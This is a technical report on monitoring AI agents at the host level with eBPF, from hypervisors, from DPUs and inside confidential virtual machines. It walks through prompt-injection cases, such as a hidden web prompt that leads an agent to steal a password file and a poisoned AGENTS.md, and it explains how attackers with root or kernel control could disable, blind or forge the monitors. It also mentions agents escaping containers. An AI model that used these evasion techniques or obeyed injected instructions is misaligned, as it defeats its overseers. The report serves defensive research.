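The runtime encrypts those messages before they leave the host, so AgentSight attaches uprobes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes can copy text before `SSL_write` encrypts it and after `SSL_read` decrypts it. A tracepoint and several kprobes record the agent's actions. To limit the volume, a filter in the kernel discards events from any process that the agent did not start directly or indirectly.

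Zheng and colleagues use three clues to link a model's reply to the actions that follow:

- Ancestry: the agent, or a process descended from it, performed the action.
- Time: the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, then reads the linked trace and returns a written assessment with a confidence score.

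In the injection test, the user asked a coding agent to download and build a project. The project's README sent the agent to the web page with the hidden prompt. The prompt presented the theft of the password file as a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

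This was a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises false alarms on ordinary work. Their other two case studies were about performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking shared files.

The second model may also be open to attack, since the trace can include the hidden text that fooled the agent. An attacker who expects such a monitor could add instructions for it, and the case studies did not test this.

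### What the links show about one email

Suppose SendEmail starts a mail program and passes it the recipient's address as an argument. The table shows what a monitor like AgentSight would capture in three hijacks of Alice's task.

| Cause | Address in the model's reply | Address passed to the mail program | How a defender could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instruction in the document | The attacker's | The attacker's | Alice's request, also captured, names Bob |
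| Compromised package changes the model's request | Bob's | The attacker's | The two addresses differ |
| False entry in the staff directory | The attacker's | The attacker's | Only by checking the directory |

The monitor is most useful in the second case because the probe copies the reply as it leaves the encryption library, before a package such as LiteLLM can alter it. AgentSight uses matching arguments to link events but doesn't report differences, so a defender would need to add that check or rely on the second model to spot the mismatch.

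The comparison also depends on how the tool works. If the runtime sends the email itself instead of starting a mail program, the kernel probes record a connection to the mail server but no recipient.

### Actions that happen after the agent has exited

In the scheduled-script attack, the agent writes a malicious script and exits, and cron runs the script an hour later. Bao and colleagues explain that AgentSight would miss cron running the script because cron is not a descendant of the agent, so the kernel filter discards its events. Removing the filter would not be enough, because the one-hour delay is 7,200 times as long as the widest time window. The script's filename might still match, but that would not prove it is the same file, because different files can have the same name.

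AgentLoupe attaches a label to everything the agent touches. When it recognises a new prompt in the captured text, it creates a number for that exchange and gives it to the thread (a line of execution within a process) that sent the prompt. The number then spreads by fixed rules:

- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- A file receives the label of the process that writes to it.
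- A process that opens or executes a labelled file takes on the file's label.
- A socket receives the label of a process that connects or sends data through it, and passes that label to a process that receives the data.

If exchange 7 led to the script, the script and the schedule both receive label 7 when the agent writes them. Cron takes on the label when it opens the schedule, and the shell that cron starts inherits the label. The shell's connection to the attacker's server therefore has label 7, even though the agent exited an hour earlier. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in eBPF maps, so it needs no changes to the kernel or the agent.

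Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, they asked the agent to install the scheduled script. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and traced the later connection back to the exchange that produced the script. As in AgentSight, a language model then assessed the trace and reported an attack with a confidence of 0.95.

The second attack spanned two sessions. The first added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. The later one received an ordinary request and ran the command in the file, which printed "hacked". AgentLoupe gave the new request its own label and recorded a reference to the old one, so an investigator could follow the link without treating both sessions as one chain. This test produced 126 log entries, and the model's confidence was 0.90.

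Both results support the design, but the developers chose the attacks to demonstrate it. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on either attack, but inferred that it would fail from how it works. That reasoning is sound for the scheduled script, given the filter and the time window.

AgentLoupe describes its labels as giving "definitive" links, although the error rates have yet to be measured. Once cron has label 7, for example, unrelated jobs it starts could inherit the label and be falsely linked to the agent. Administrators can make labels expire, but a short expiry time would break the delayed links that AgentLoupe is meant to preserve.

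### Performance costs

Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues averaged five runs and also tested AgentSight on their own machine. The percentages show how much longer each task took with monitoring than without it.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe, complete |
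| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of "less than 3%" is the average of the three original figures, two of which are above 3%. Variation between runs is probably large enough to matter, since an agent can take a different number of steps each time. AgentLoupe's negative figure, taken literally, would mean that monitoring made the computer faster. With only three or five runs, a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

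The overhead of passing on labels looks more real, at least for compilation, where it added nearly eight percentage points. Bao and colleagues write that compilation minimises this overhead, but their figures show the opposite. A higher overhead makes sense there because compiling software involves many file operations and few messages to the model.

These slowdowns are small for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. They don't include the analysis by AgentSight's second model, which runs separately from the agent's task. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many resources that analysis uses.

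### Are the boundaries "tamper-proof"?

Zheng and colleagues do not say which attackers their "tamper-proof" boundaries should withstand. They tested against a level 1 attacker, whereas Gan and colleagues argue that an attacker with root or kernel control can blind such a monitor.

*ClawLess* (2026) falls between the two. It also monitors agents with BPF, but assumes that any agent will eventually turn malicious and can carry out sophisticated attacks on security mechanisms. It therefore treats the agent and the software in its container as untrusted and isolates them from the rest of the system. This corresponds to level 2, and the monitoring works only if the agent does not break out of its container and reach the kernel.

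The table covers each part of the monitor and has a separate column for root, because root can disable much of the monitor without exploiting a kernel flaw. The table is for the case where the agent has an ordinary account and the monitor runs under a different one.

| Part of the monitor | Level 2: code with the agent's rights | Root, without control of the kernel | Level 3: control of the kernel |
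| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes on system calls | Cannot remove them | Can remove them | Can remove them or falsify their output |
| Probes on the encryption library | Cannot remove them, but controls the process they observe | Can remove them | Can remove them or falsify their output |
| Events in the ring buffer | May be able to overload it | Can stop the program that reads it | Can change or delete events |
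| User-space program and its files | No access | Can stop the program and edit the files | Same as root |
| Copies already on another machine | No access | No access | No access |

The system-call probes can therefore fairly be called "tamper-proof" against an attacker with an ordinary account. The term is less accurate for the captured prompts and replies, because a level 2 attacker controls the process that handles them. Neither is tamper-proof against an attacker with root access. Even without root, code with the agent's rights may act in ways that a particular set of probes does not record, so a missing event is weaker evidence than a recorded one.

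### Restricting who can change the monitor

The simplest protection is to deny the agent the rights needed to load or remove eBPF programs. Its account should not have root access, `CAP_BPF` or the much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. An administrator can also set `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` to stop ordinary accounts from loading the limited programs that Linux may otherwise allow. Running the agent in a privileged container removes most of this protection, because programs inside it have many of root's powers over the host.

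The monitor's user-space program needs protection too. The kernel normally unloads an eBPF program once nothing refers to it, so stopping the user-space program can remove the probes. Developers can "pin" an eBPF program to keep it loaded, but root can remove the pin.

Kernel lockdown is an optional Linux feature that makes it harder for root to gain control of the kernel. Its integrity mode blocks several ways of changing the running kernel, such as loading an unsigned module. Its confidentiality mode also prevents root from reading kernel memory, but it restricts kprobes, which can stop monitors like AgentSight from working. Integrity mode is therefore more practical for monitoring agents. Neither mode stops an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel.

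### Signed eBPF programs in late 2026

An attacker with root access might also load a malicious eBPF program, for example to interfere with the data other programs receive. Requiring a digital signature on every program would prevent this if the attacker had no trusted key.

An ordinary signature does not work because the user-space program changes the bytecode to suit each kernel, so the version that reaches the kernel no longer matches the one the developer signed. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) describes KP Singh's solution, which kernel developers accepted for Linux 6.18. The developer signs a small BPF program called a loader, which is the same on every machine. The kernel checks the loader's signature, and the loader then checks the real program against a stored hash and installs it. According to KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.18*, policies that use these signatures were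 left for future work.

Developers disagreed about the order of these checks. Linux security modules are optional parts of the kernel that can allow or refuse an operation. In Singh's original design, they decided after the kernel had checked the loader but before the loader had checked the real program. Paul Moore, who maintains the security module system, objected that a module could record a load as successful even though it later failed. Singh replied that a trusted loader that checks a hash gives the same guarantee as a signature over everything. Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, rejected a patch by Blaise Boscaccy that would have changed the order.

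The dispute continued in 2026 over Hornet, a security module with its own signing scheme. Singh (2026), in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, argued that having two schemes would complicate work for everyone who distributes BPF programs. In June, Torvalds (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, declined to override the BPF maintainers' objections to the security developers' work. He said he was not an expert and had to trust the maintainers, but might change his mind.

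A month later, on 8 July, the BPF developers accepted *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026) into their development tree. This set of patches addresses much of the original complaint by making the kernel itself check a signature that covers both the loader and the program it will install. The check happens before a security module decides whether to allow the load.

Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* lists "stricter handling of signed BPF programs" among the release's security changes. Given the timing, this probably refers to the July patches.

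As of late 2026, Linux can check signatures on eBPF programs but does not require them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, unsigned programs still load as before. The kernel only records whether a program had a valid signature, and a security module has to reject those that did not. The documentation mentions IPE, an existing module for enforcing system policy, as a possible option, but neither IPE nor any similar module does this yet. An administrator who wants to require signatures must write the rule as a BPF program, and the documentation includes an example.

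Many servers will not have the newest version of the checks for some time. Linuxiac expects rolling-release distributions, which update continuously, to adopt Linux 7.3 first. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance, AMD Zen 6 Preparations* reports that either 7.3 or 7.4 could become this year's long-term support version, the kind many organisations prefer for servers.

A signing rule must also specify which keys to trust. The process that loads a program can supply its own keyring, or set of keys, and a valid signature then shows only that the process signed what it loaded. In August, the kernel developer Daniel Borkmann proposed a separate keyring that the machine's operator would fill during startup and then close to new keys. Root could still empty this keyring unless the operator also removed the permission to do so. Programs that depended on the keyring could then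 not load until the next restart. These could include the monitor, if an attacker had just stopped it.

Even under a perfect signing rule, a signature shows only where a program came from and that nobody has altered it, not that the program is safe. The Linux kernel documentation on Hornet also treats attacks that happen after a program has loaded as out of scope. An attacker with root access can therefore remove a correctly signed monitor without a key.

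### Checking from outside that events still arrive

Since root can stop the monitor, another machine should check that the monitor is still working. The monitor can send its events to that machine. At irregular intervals, the machine also sends the host a request to perform a harmless test action, such as opening a file with a random name. If the matching event does not arrive, an administrator should investigate.

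These tests are better than a regular "still running" message, which the user-space program could keep sending after its probes had gone. Tests about a minute apart would let the outside machine detect missing probes after roughly a minute, though it could not recover the events lost in between. A network fault or an overloaded host would look the same at first, so some alarms would be false.

The test works well against an attacker who stops the monitor or removes its probes, but an attacker who controls the kernel can let the test events through and suppress only the events that would reveal the attack.

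## Why a compromised host cannot prove its own records true

An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify every record the host makes of its own activity. If the forgery is good enough, no analysis of those records can detect it. Probability theory gives the exact limit on detection, but it is less certain whether attackers can forge records well enough to reach that limit in practice.

### The limit on any detector

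Suppose a detector reads all the records from one run of Alice's task and either raises an alarm or does not. Records differ between legitimate runs because times, file sizes and the model's wording vary. Let *P* be the probability distribution of records from legitimate runs, and *Q* the distribution of records from hijacked runs after the attacker has forged them.

The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of records. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common.

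An alarm rule is simply a set *A* of records that trigger the alarm. Its true-positive rate is *Q*(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *P*(*A*), so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate = *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)

≤ max over all sets *B* of |*Q*(*B*) − *P*(*B*)| = TV(*P*, *Q*).

A rule that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of fixed rules, so it has the same limit. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves an equivalent result and shows that one rule reaches the limit exactly. That rule raises an alarm whenever the records are at least as likely under *Q* as under *P*.

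For example, suppose the only useful record is whether the host contacted an unfamiliar server, which happens in 2% of legitimate runs and 60% of hijacked ones. The distance between the two distributions is 0.58. Raising an alarm on every unfamiliar server catches 60% of hijacked runs and falsely flags 2% of legitimate ones, and no other rule using this record can achieve a wider gap between those two rates.

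If the attacker can make *Q* equal *P*, the distance between them is zero and the detection rate must equal the false-positive rate. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate then catches 1% of hijacks, the same as if it raised an alarm at random in one run out of 100. Evolving log keys do not change this for entries written after the takeover.

Real detectors usually fall short of the limit because the best rule requires exact knowledge of both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticises earlier work on detecting AI-written text for assuming this knowledge. Defenders of agents can't safely assume it either, because they rarely know what the next hijack will look like, and one user's normal work may look strange on another's computer. The attacker may know more, since someone who controls the host can often read its old logs and learn what normal records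 look like.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how far nine language models fell short of the best possible score when they acted as monitors. Each model read a reply from an online service and had to decide whether a value in it belonged to the user or to another customer. The score averaged the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies approved, so guessing would earn 50%. When both values came at random from the same pool, no monitor could do better than guessing, and all nine models scored about 50%. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%.

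Telling the models what to check raised their average on the wrong-type leaks from 58.9% to 83.8%, but they stayed at chance when the distance was zero. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current. Newer models might do better on the visible leaks, but no model can do better than chance when the distance is zero.

### A second checker on the same host

Defenders often add a second monitor because an attacker seems unlikely to fool both. If two monitors each miss 10% of hijacks independently, together they miss 1%.

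The calculation changes if both monitors depend on the same kernel, because an attacker who controls it can deceive both at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens in 5% of hijacks. The share that both monitors miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 6%.

A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this to about 5.1%, but no number of monitors on that host could bring it below 5%.

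If the second monitor reads the same records as the first, it adds no information, so the distance between *P* and *Q* stays the same. If it collects its own records, *P* and *Q* become distributions over pairs of records. An attacker who controls the kernel can still forge both records in a pair, though this is harder because they must agree with each other.

A more sophisticated checker has the same limit. Some of Xu's monitors had to predict how the service would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, then compare the two replies, and they scored 50.4%. Raising the score to 90.0% required both the reply from a real second run, which was new evidence, and a rule for comparing the two replies.

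*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a checker inside the system it checks. The design adds records and checks to the runtime at points where the agent's working state changes, such as when the runtime condenses a long conversation or restores an earlier state. The researchers tested it with faults they introduced on purpose. The design is a sensible way to find corrupted memory, but code with the agent's rights could normally change the checks as well as the records.

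### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made an older version of this argument in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a program the computer can run:

1. He changed the source code of the C compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and secretly add a password of his own to it.
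2. He added a second change, so that the compiler would also recognise its own source code and put both changes into any new copy of itself.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler, and anyone who compiled the login program got one that accepted Thompson's password. Reading either program's source would not reveal the tampering. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can protect someone from untrusted code. He added that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels of a system, and almost impossible to find in the processor's microcode, the instructions built into the chip.

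An agent's logs have a similar problem to the source code. They can be consistent and still be false, because someone reading them cannot inspect the kernel that produced them.

According to *Trusting Trust*, an online page of notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack. But his hidden code mishandled a piece of text, which made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Somebody noticed the growth, and the people investigating it accidentally removed the backdoor when they rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level form of the program.

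A marginal note on a copy of Thompson's lecture cites a later countermeasure from a PhD dissertation. The defender rebuilds the suspect compiler using an independent one and compares the results. The defender still has to trust that the attacker has not corrupted both compilers in the same way, because the method fails if they have.

### Before the attacker controls the kernel

The argument for *Q* = *P* applies only to attackers at level 3, and most hijacks probably never reach that level. An injected instruction that makes Alice's agent email a stranger gives the attacker no power over the kernel, so a probe's record of the connection remains reliable. The OpenAI agents that gained root access in July 2026 are an exception, but nobody seems to have measured how common such exceptions are among hijacked agents.

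An attacker who reaches the kernel must first operate without full control. During that time, the host may record the exploit and send the entry to another machine. The attacker cannot take back that copy, even though they can forge every later entry on the host.

This puts a lower limit on the distance between *P* and *Q*. A detector can ignore the later records, so the distance for the complete set is at least the distance for the early ones. Suppose 40% of takeovers start a program that appears in 1% of legitimate runs, and the record of it leaves the host in time. A detector that flags this program will catch 40% of takeovers with a 1% false-alarm rate, however good the later forgeries are.

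Each log entry has to be sent off the host before an exploit can finish. WinSeal usually manages this even against the fastest exploit that Mishra and Sekar timed, but auditd under heavy load is far too slow. The entries also have to contain recognisable signs of the exploit, and an attack on an unknown kernel flaw might consist entirely of system calls that ordinary programs make.

Another approach is to record a request before the host carries it out. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes sending each of the agent's events to an isolated logging environment. Fixed rules there select some pending actions for a language model to review, and the model can block an action before it finishes. If hidden text told Alice's agent to run an exploit, the logging environment would have a record of the request before the exploit started. But malicious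 code in a compromised package could run the same exploit without any request from the agent, so there might be no event to log.

### How hard it is to forge consistent records

An attacker who wants to hide a second SendEmail has to remove more than one log entry. The call may appear in the runtime's trace, and separate entries may record the mail program starting, the file it opened and its connection to the server. The remaining entries must still make sense without them. To change the recipient of an existing email, the attacker has to replace entries with false ones that agree with each other.

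Several experiments have tested how well people can tamper with digital evidence, using copies of disks and memory rather than agent logs. In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), students added traces of a network connection to a copy of a computer's memory. Largely the same group of students, along with teams of professionals at a forensics conference, then tried to tell the forgeries from genuine copies. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with those of an earlier experiment and of new ones in which students removed traces of a website visit.

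The last column of the table gives the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Forger's task | Analysts | Forgeries caught | Genuine copies called forgeries | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a website visit to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 80 points |
| Add a connection to memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 0 of 12 | 80 points |
| Add a connection to memory | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 8 of 92 | 74 points |
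| Remove a website visit, first study | Students | 20 of 31 | 0 of 12 | 65 points |
| Remove a website visit, repeat study | Students | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 76 points |
| Remove a website visit, repeat study | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 17 of 47 | 27 points |

Sampling error aside, the distance between the forged and genuine copies must have been at least the difference in the last column. So most of these forgeries were far from perfect, even though the forgers could change any part of the copy with any tool. Some of their methods left new traces. When the forgers in the earlier disk experiment had to use an automatic script, the analysts classified all six copies correctly.

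The results also suggest that deletion is easier to hide than invention. The main evidence is that the professionals did much worse on the removal task. The small numbers and the difference between the two student removal studies are reasons for caution.

These forgers were weaker than a capable level 3 attacker in some ways. The students who altered the memory copies had no experience with that kind of evidence. They also worked on a finished copy, while an attacker in the kernel can falsify events as they happen. One of the most successful professional teams thought adding data to a running system would be easier. The analysts knew that forgeries were likely and looked for them, so a company that checks its logs only after a complaint would probably catch fewer forgeries.

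Small flaws can add up across many records. For independent records, the total distance is at most the sum of the separate distances, a standard result given in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025). If each of 20 forged entries differs from a genuine one by 0.001, the total is at most 0.02, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 3% of the hijacks. But *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows, provided each one has some flaw. An attacker therefore does best to forge as little as possible. The attacker may only need to let Alice's real task run normally, keep its genuine records and suppress the entries for the extra email.

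### Is forgery "effortless"?

Gan and colleagues write that an attacker with root access can "effortlessly" forge provenance records, blind eBPF sensors or suppress telemetry. "Effortlessly" is about right for suppression, because root can stop auditd or remove a probe with a command or two. However, a server that checks for regular records will soon detect the gap.

The claim is too strong for forgery. The ClawGuard experiments assume root access and do not test whether anyone can produce convincing false records. The disk and memory experiments suggest that forging records takes skill, at least by hand. Someone could write a good forging tool that other attackers could use with little effort, but it would have to handle each host's particular mix of logs and account for any copies already sent off the host.

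The paper's more cautious claim that host records are valuable while the operating system is trustworthy is easier to defend. For most agents, it supports keeping the host's records and quickly sending copies off the host. But for a machine that handles large payments, Gan and colleagues are right to plan for a perfect forgery, because a defender who finds nothing wrong in the records can't tell whether the run was honest or a skilled attacker forged them.

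### Four questions for an outside monitor

The detection limit also applies to a monitor outside the host, with *P* and *Q* now describing what that monitor records. But an outside monitor changes what the attacker must do to make them equal. A kernel attacker can email Alice's document to a stranger and delete the host's record of it. To avoid leaving a record in the company mail server's log, the attacker must either break into that server too or send the document some other way.

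Moving the monitor therefore changes what the defender has to trust, but the defender still has to trust something. Four questions help in judging any such monitor:

1. What must the defender trust?
2. What can the monitor see?
3. What can the host still feed it?
4. How would anyone notice if it went silent?

The table answers them for the mail server's log and for ClawGuard, which listens to the host's radio emissions.

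| Question | Mail server's log | ClawGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must the defender trust? | The server, its administrators and its way of identifying accounts | The radio receivers, the software that analyses their signals and a separate copy of the intended workflow |
| What can it see? | Email that passes through this server | Patterns of processor and memory activity, but not the recipient of an email |
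| What can the host still feed it? | Any email that Alice's account may send | Work that the attacker has shaped to resemble a permitted action |
| How would anyone notice silence? | A test email that should appear in the log | A proposed "signal-degraded" warning when interference drowns out the signal |

Even a completely secure monitor depends on what the host feeds it. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious action with the same emissions as a permitted one may escape ClawGuard. They also exclude attackers who tamper with the receivers or jam them with their own transmitter.

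A broken monitor can look the same as one with nothing to report, so a missing signal should count as "unknown" rather than as a clean result. The defender also has to decide in advance what the agent may do while the signal is missing. If Alice's agent can keep sending email while the monitor is down, an attacker only has to interrupt the monitor long enough to send one.

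## Monitoring from a hypervisor, a separate processor or an enclave

A monitor can run on the same physical machine as the agent but out of reach of the agent's operating system. It can run in the hypervisor, on a separate processor that reads the machine's memory, or in memory that the hardware prevents the kernel from accessing. In any of these places, it should survive an attacker at level 3. The places differ greatly in how much of a tool call the monitor can see and how easily that attacker can mislead it.

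### Reading a virtual machine from outside

Suppose Alice's agent runs in a virtual machine, called the guest. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) lists small virtual machines such as Firecracker's among the current ways to isolate an agent. The hypervisor manages the guest's memory, so a monitor in the hypervisor can read it. This technique is called virtual machine introspection, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed in 2003, according to *RealmEye* (2026).

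*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives the original case for it. The guest cannot change the monitor's code, the monitor can see the guest's entire state, and it can capture the instructions the guest issues. But what the monitor sees is raw bytes. To list the processes on a Linux guest, it typically does the following:

1. It reads the virtual processor's registers to find the guest's page tables, which record where each part of the guest's memory is.
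2. It uses a map of that exact kernel version to find `init_task`, the first entry in the kernel's list of processes.
3. It follows a pointer from each entry to the next and reads each process's name, number and account.
4. It follows further pointers from each entry to the process's open files and network connections.

Much of the later research tried to automate this reconstruction. *RealmEye* mentions Virtuoso, which used automated training, and VMST, which redirected a kernel's data accesses. It also describes LibVMI as the standard open-source tool.

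A monitor can take snapshots at fixed intervals or wait for a particular event. For SendEmail, an event-driven monitor could pause the guest each time its kernel starts a program, then read the program's name and arguments. If the runtime passes the recipient's address to the mail program as an argument, the monitor records the address.

Snapshots are much less reliable here. If the mail program runs for *d* seconds and the monitor takes a snapshot every *T* seconds, the chance that at least one snapshot includes the running program is

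min(1, *d*/*T*).

A mail program that runs for 0.2 seconds has a 4% chance of appearing when snapshots are five seconds apart. A later snapshot might find traces in memory the program has released, but the kernel may already have reused that memory.

More frequent checks take more time from the guest. Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues (2025) say in *BlueGuard* that existing introspection systems either compete with the virtual machines for the processor or perform poorly.

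Even a complete record of processes and files does not close the semantic gap. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a new scheduled task is benign or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. A hypervisor could search the runtime's memory for that request, but this would require knowledge of how each runtime stores its messages.

### How a compromised guest misleads the monitor

The guest's kernel writes the data that the monitor reads. A program can run without an entry in the kernel's process list, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove a malicious program from the list but leave it in the separate queue that determines what runs next. A monitor that relies on the list will miss the program even if it reads memory correctly.

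A better monitor checks data that the processor has to use. Before an ordinary program runs, the kernel must load the address of its page tables into a processor register. The hypervisor can record these addresses and look for one that does not belong to any listed process. The attacker can evade this check by running the malicious code inside an existing process or the kernel itself.

An attacker can also falsify the details of a listed process. The monitor might find Bob's address in the mail program's arguments while code that the attacker has added to the program sends the email to somebody else. The monitor's log would then show the wrong recipient, even though nobody had tampered with the log.

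*RealmEye* calls introspection invisible to attackers inside the guest, even those with full control of its kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* says only that it is difficult to detect. The weaker claim is safer because stopping a guest takes time, and the guest may be able to measure the delay. An attacker who works out the snapshot schedule can remove traces of the attack before each snapshot.

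Introspection fails completely at level 4 if the attacker controls the hypervisor. This is a realistic concern. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting configuration mistakes and software flaws. An agent that escapes into the hypervisor can also change the monitor.

### Copilot and data processing units

A monitor on a separate processor does not depend on the hypervisor's code. Petroni and colleagues built an early version in 2004 called Copilot, a card with its own processor that plugged into the host. It read the kernel's memory directly and compared hashes of the parts that should not change with known good values. They reported that it detected 12 real rootkits (malicious programs that hide inside an operating system), each within 30 seconds, and slowed the host by less than 1%.

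The modern equivalent is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Many data centres already use DPUs to handle network traffic. A DPU reads the host's memory through direct memory access, which lets a device fetch data without involving the host's processor.

BlueGuard runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-2 DPU. It can inspect virtual machines, the hypervisor underneath them, and machines that have no hypervisor, and it can cut an infected machine off from the network. Orenbach and colleagues report that it detected changes 4.3 times as fast as earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. These are a vendor's figures, since all but one of BlueGuard's developers worked for NVIDIA.

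Liu, Xing and colleagues reported a similar result on overhead for an academic design in *Remote Direct Memory Introspection*. They used network cards to fetch the memory and programmable network devices to analyse it. The abstract, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Remote Direct Memory Introspection (Rice, Duke, MIT)*, reports frequent checks for rootkits with "zero CPU overhead". That measure excludes the memory and network traffic the checks cause.

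NVIDIA also offers Argus, a monitoring service for its DPUs, and lists discovering AI workloads among its uses. According to the *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, Argus identifies the host's Linux version and applies a matching memory map, much as a hypervisor monitor does. Argus reports new processes, hashes of running programs, and reverse shells, which are connections that give an outsider a command line on the machine, according to *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0*.

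StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real-Time Threat Detection* repeats NVIDIA's claim that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than traditional tools that install nothing on the host. Faster detection is not necessarily more accurate. Argus should be useful if a hidden instruction led Alice's agent to open a reverse shell. But if the agent emailed the summary to a stranger, Argus would find only the usual mail program and a connection to the usual mail server.

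NVIDIA describes another program for DPUs that hashes the read-only memory of a chosen process and checks it again at regular intervals. This would detect an attacker who altered the mail program's machine code. It would probably miss a malicious Python package such as the compromised LiteLLM, because Python keeps a package's instructions in writable memory and the attackers did not need to alter the interpreter, which is in the read-only part.

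A level 3 attacker can also mislead a DPU in ways that do not work against a hypervisor. A DPU normally cannot read the main processor's registers, so it cannot confirm which page tables the processor is using. The attacker can leave a clean copy of the kernel's data where the DPU looks and have the processor use a different copy. On a machine without a hypervisor, the kernel usually also controls the IOMMU, the hardware that determines which memory a device may read. The attacker may be able to use the IOMMU to block or redirect the DPU's reads.

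### The delay before the card reads a record

A DPU can collect audit entries as well as inspect memory. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) cites one such system, DPUaudit, which Jiang and colleagues presented in 2025 in a paper whose title includes the phrase "pull-based architecture for near-zero cost system auditing". In a pull-based design, the kernel still has to create each entry and leave it in the host's memory, but the DPU fetches it, so the host's processor does not have to send it.

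An attacker who controls the kernel can change an entry until the card fetches it. If the card reads every *T* seconds and each transfer takes *c* seconds, an entry waits at most *T* + *c* seconds, and about *T*/2 + *c* on average. The card would have to keep *T* + *c* below 8 milliseconds to be sure of saving an entry from the first step of the fastest exploit that Mishra and Sekar timed.

Ahmad and colleagues' HardLog device makes the host delay each critical call until the log entry is safely stored. A pull-based design that never makes the host wait adds less overhead, but it cannot guarantee that the entry is stored before the call runs.

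A related problem occurs when the card reads a process list. Each entry holds the address of the next, so the card has to fetch them one at a time while the host keeps running. The resulting list may mix old and new entries. A hypervisor can avoid this by pausing the guest.

### A protected log inside a confidential virtual machine

For users who do not trust the company that runs the hypervisor, processor makers offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. An enclave, such as one created with Intel's older SGX, gives similar protection to part of a single program.

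*SNPGuard* (2024) explains that SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key. The processor also keeps a table of each memory page's owner, which prevents the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages.

This protection also blocks introspection from the hypervisor. A defender who moves Alice's agent into a confidential virtual machine therefore has to put the monitor inside that machine too, somewhere the guest kernel cannot reach.

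SEV-SNP makes this possible with four privilege levels, VMPL0 to VMPL3, inside one virtual machine. *The Road to Trust* (2024) explains that code at a more privileged level can restrict less privileged code's access to each page of memory. A small service module runs at VMPL0, the most privileged level, and the kernel runs at a less privileged level. *PS-UIE* (2026) says existing systems use such modules to manage keys and protect the kernel's integrity. The 00SEVen system uses the privilege levels for introspection, and *RealmEye* aims to bring introspection to Arm's confidential virtual machines.

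Veil, a system from 2023, applied the idea to audit logs. The guest's kernel creates each entry and passes it to a more privileged logging service, which stores it in memory that the kernel cannot change. An attacker who later takes over the kernel cannot change or delete stored entries, but can still withhold or falsify new ones.

Switching between privilege levels takes time because the hypervisor has to make the switch. A hostile hypervisor could fail to do so, which would stop new log entries without altering existing ones.

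### Remote attestation in four steps

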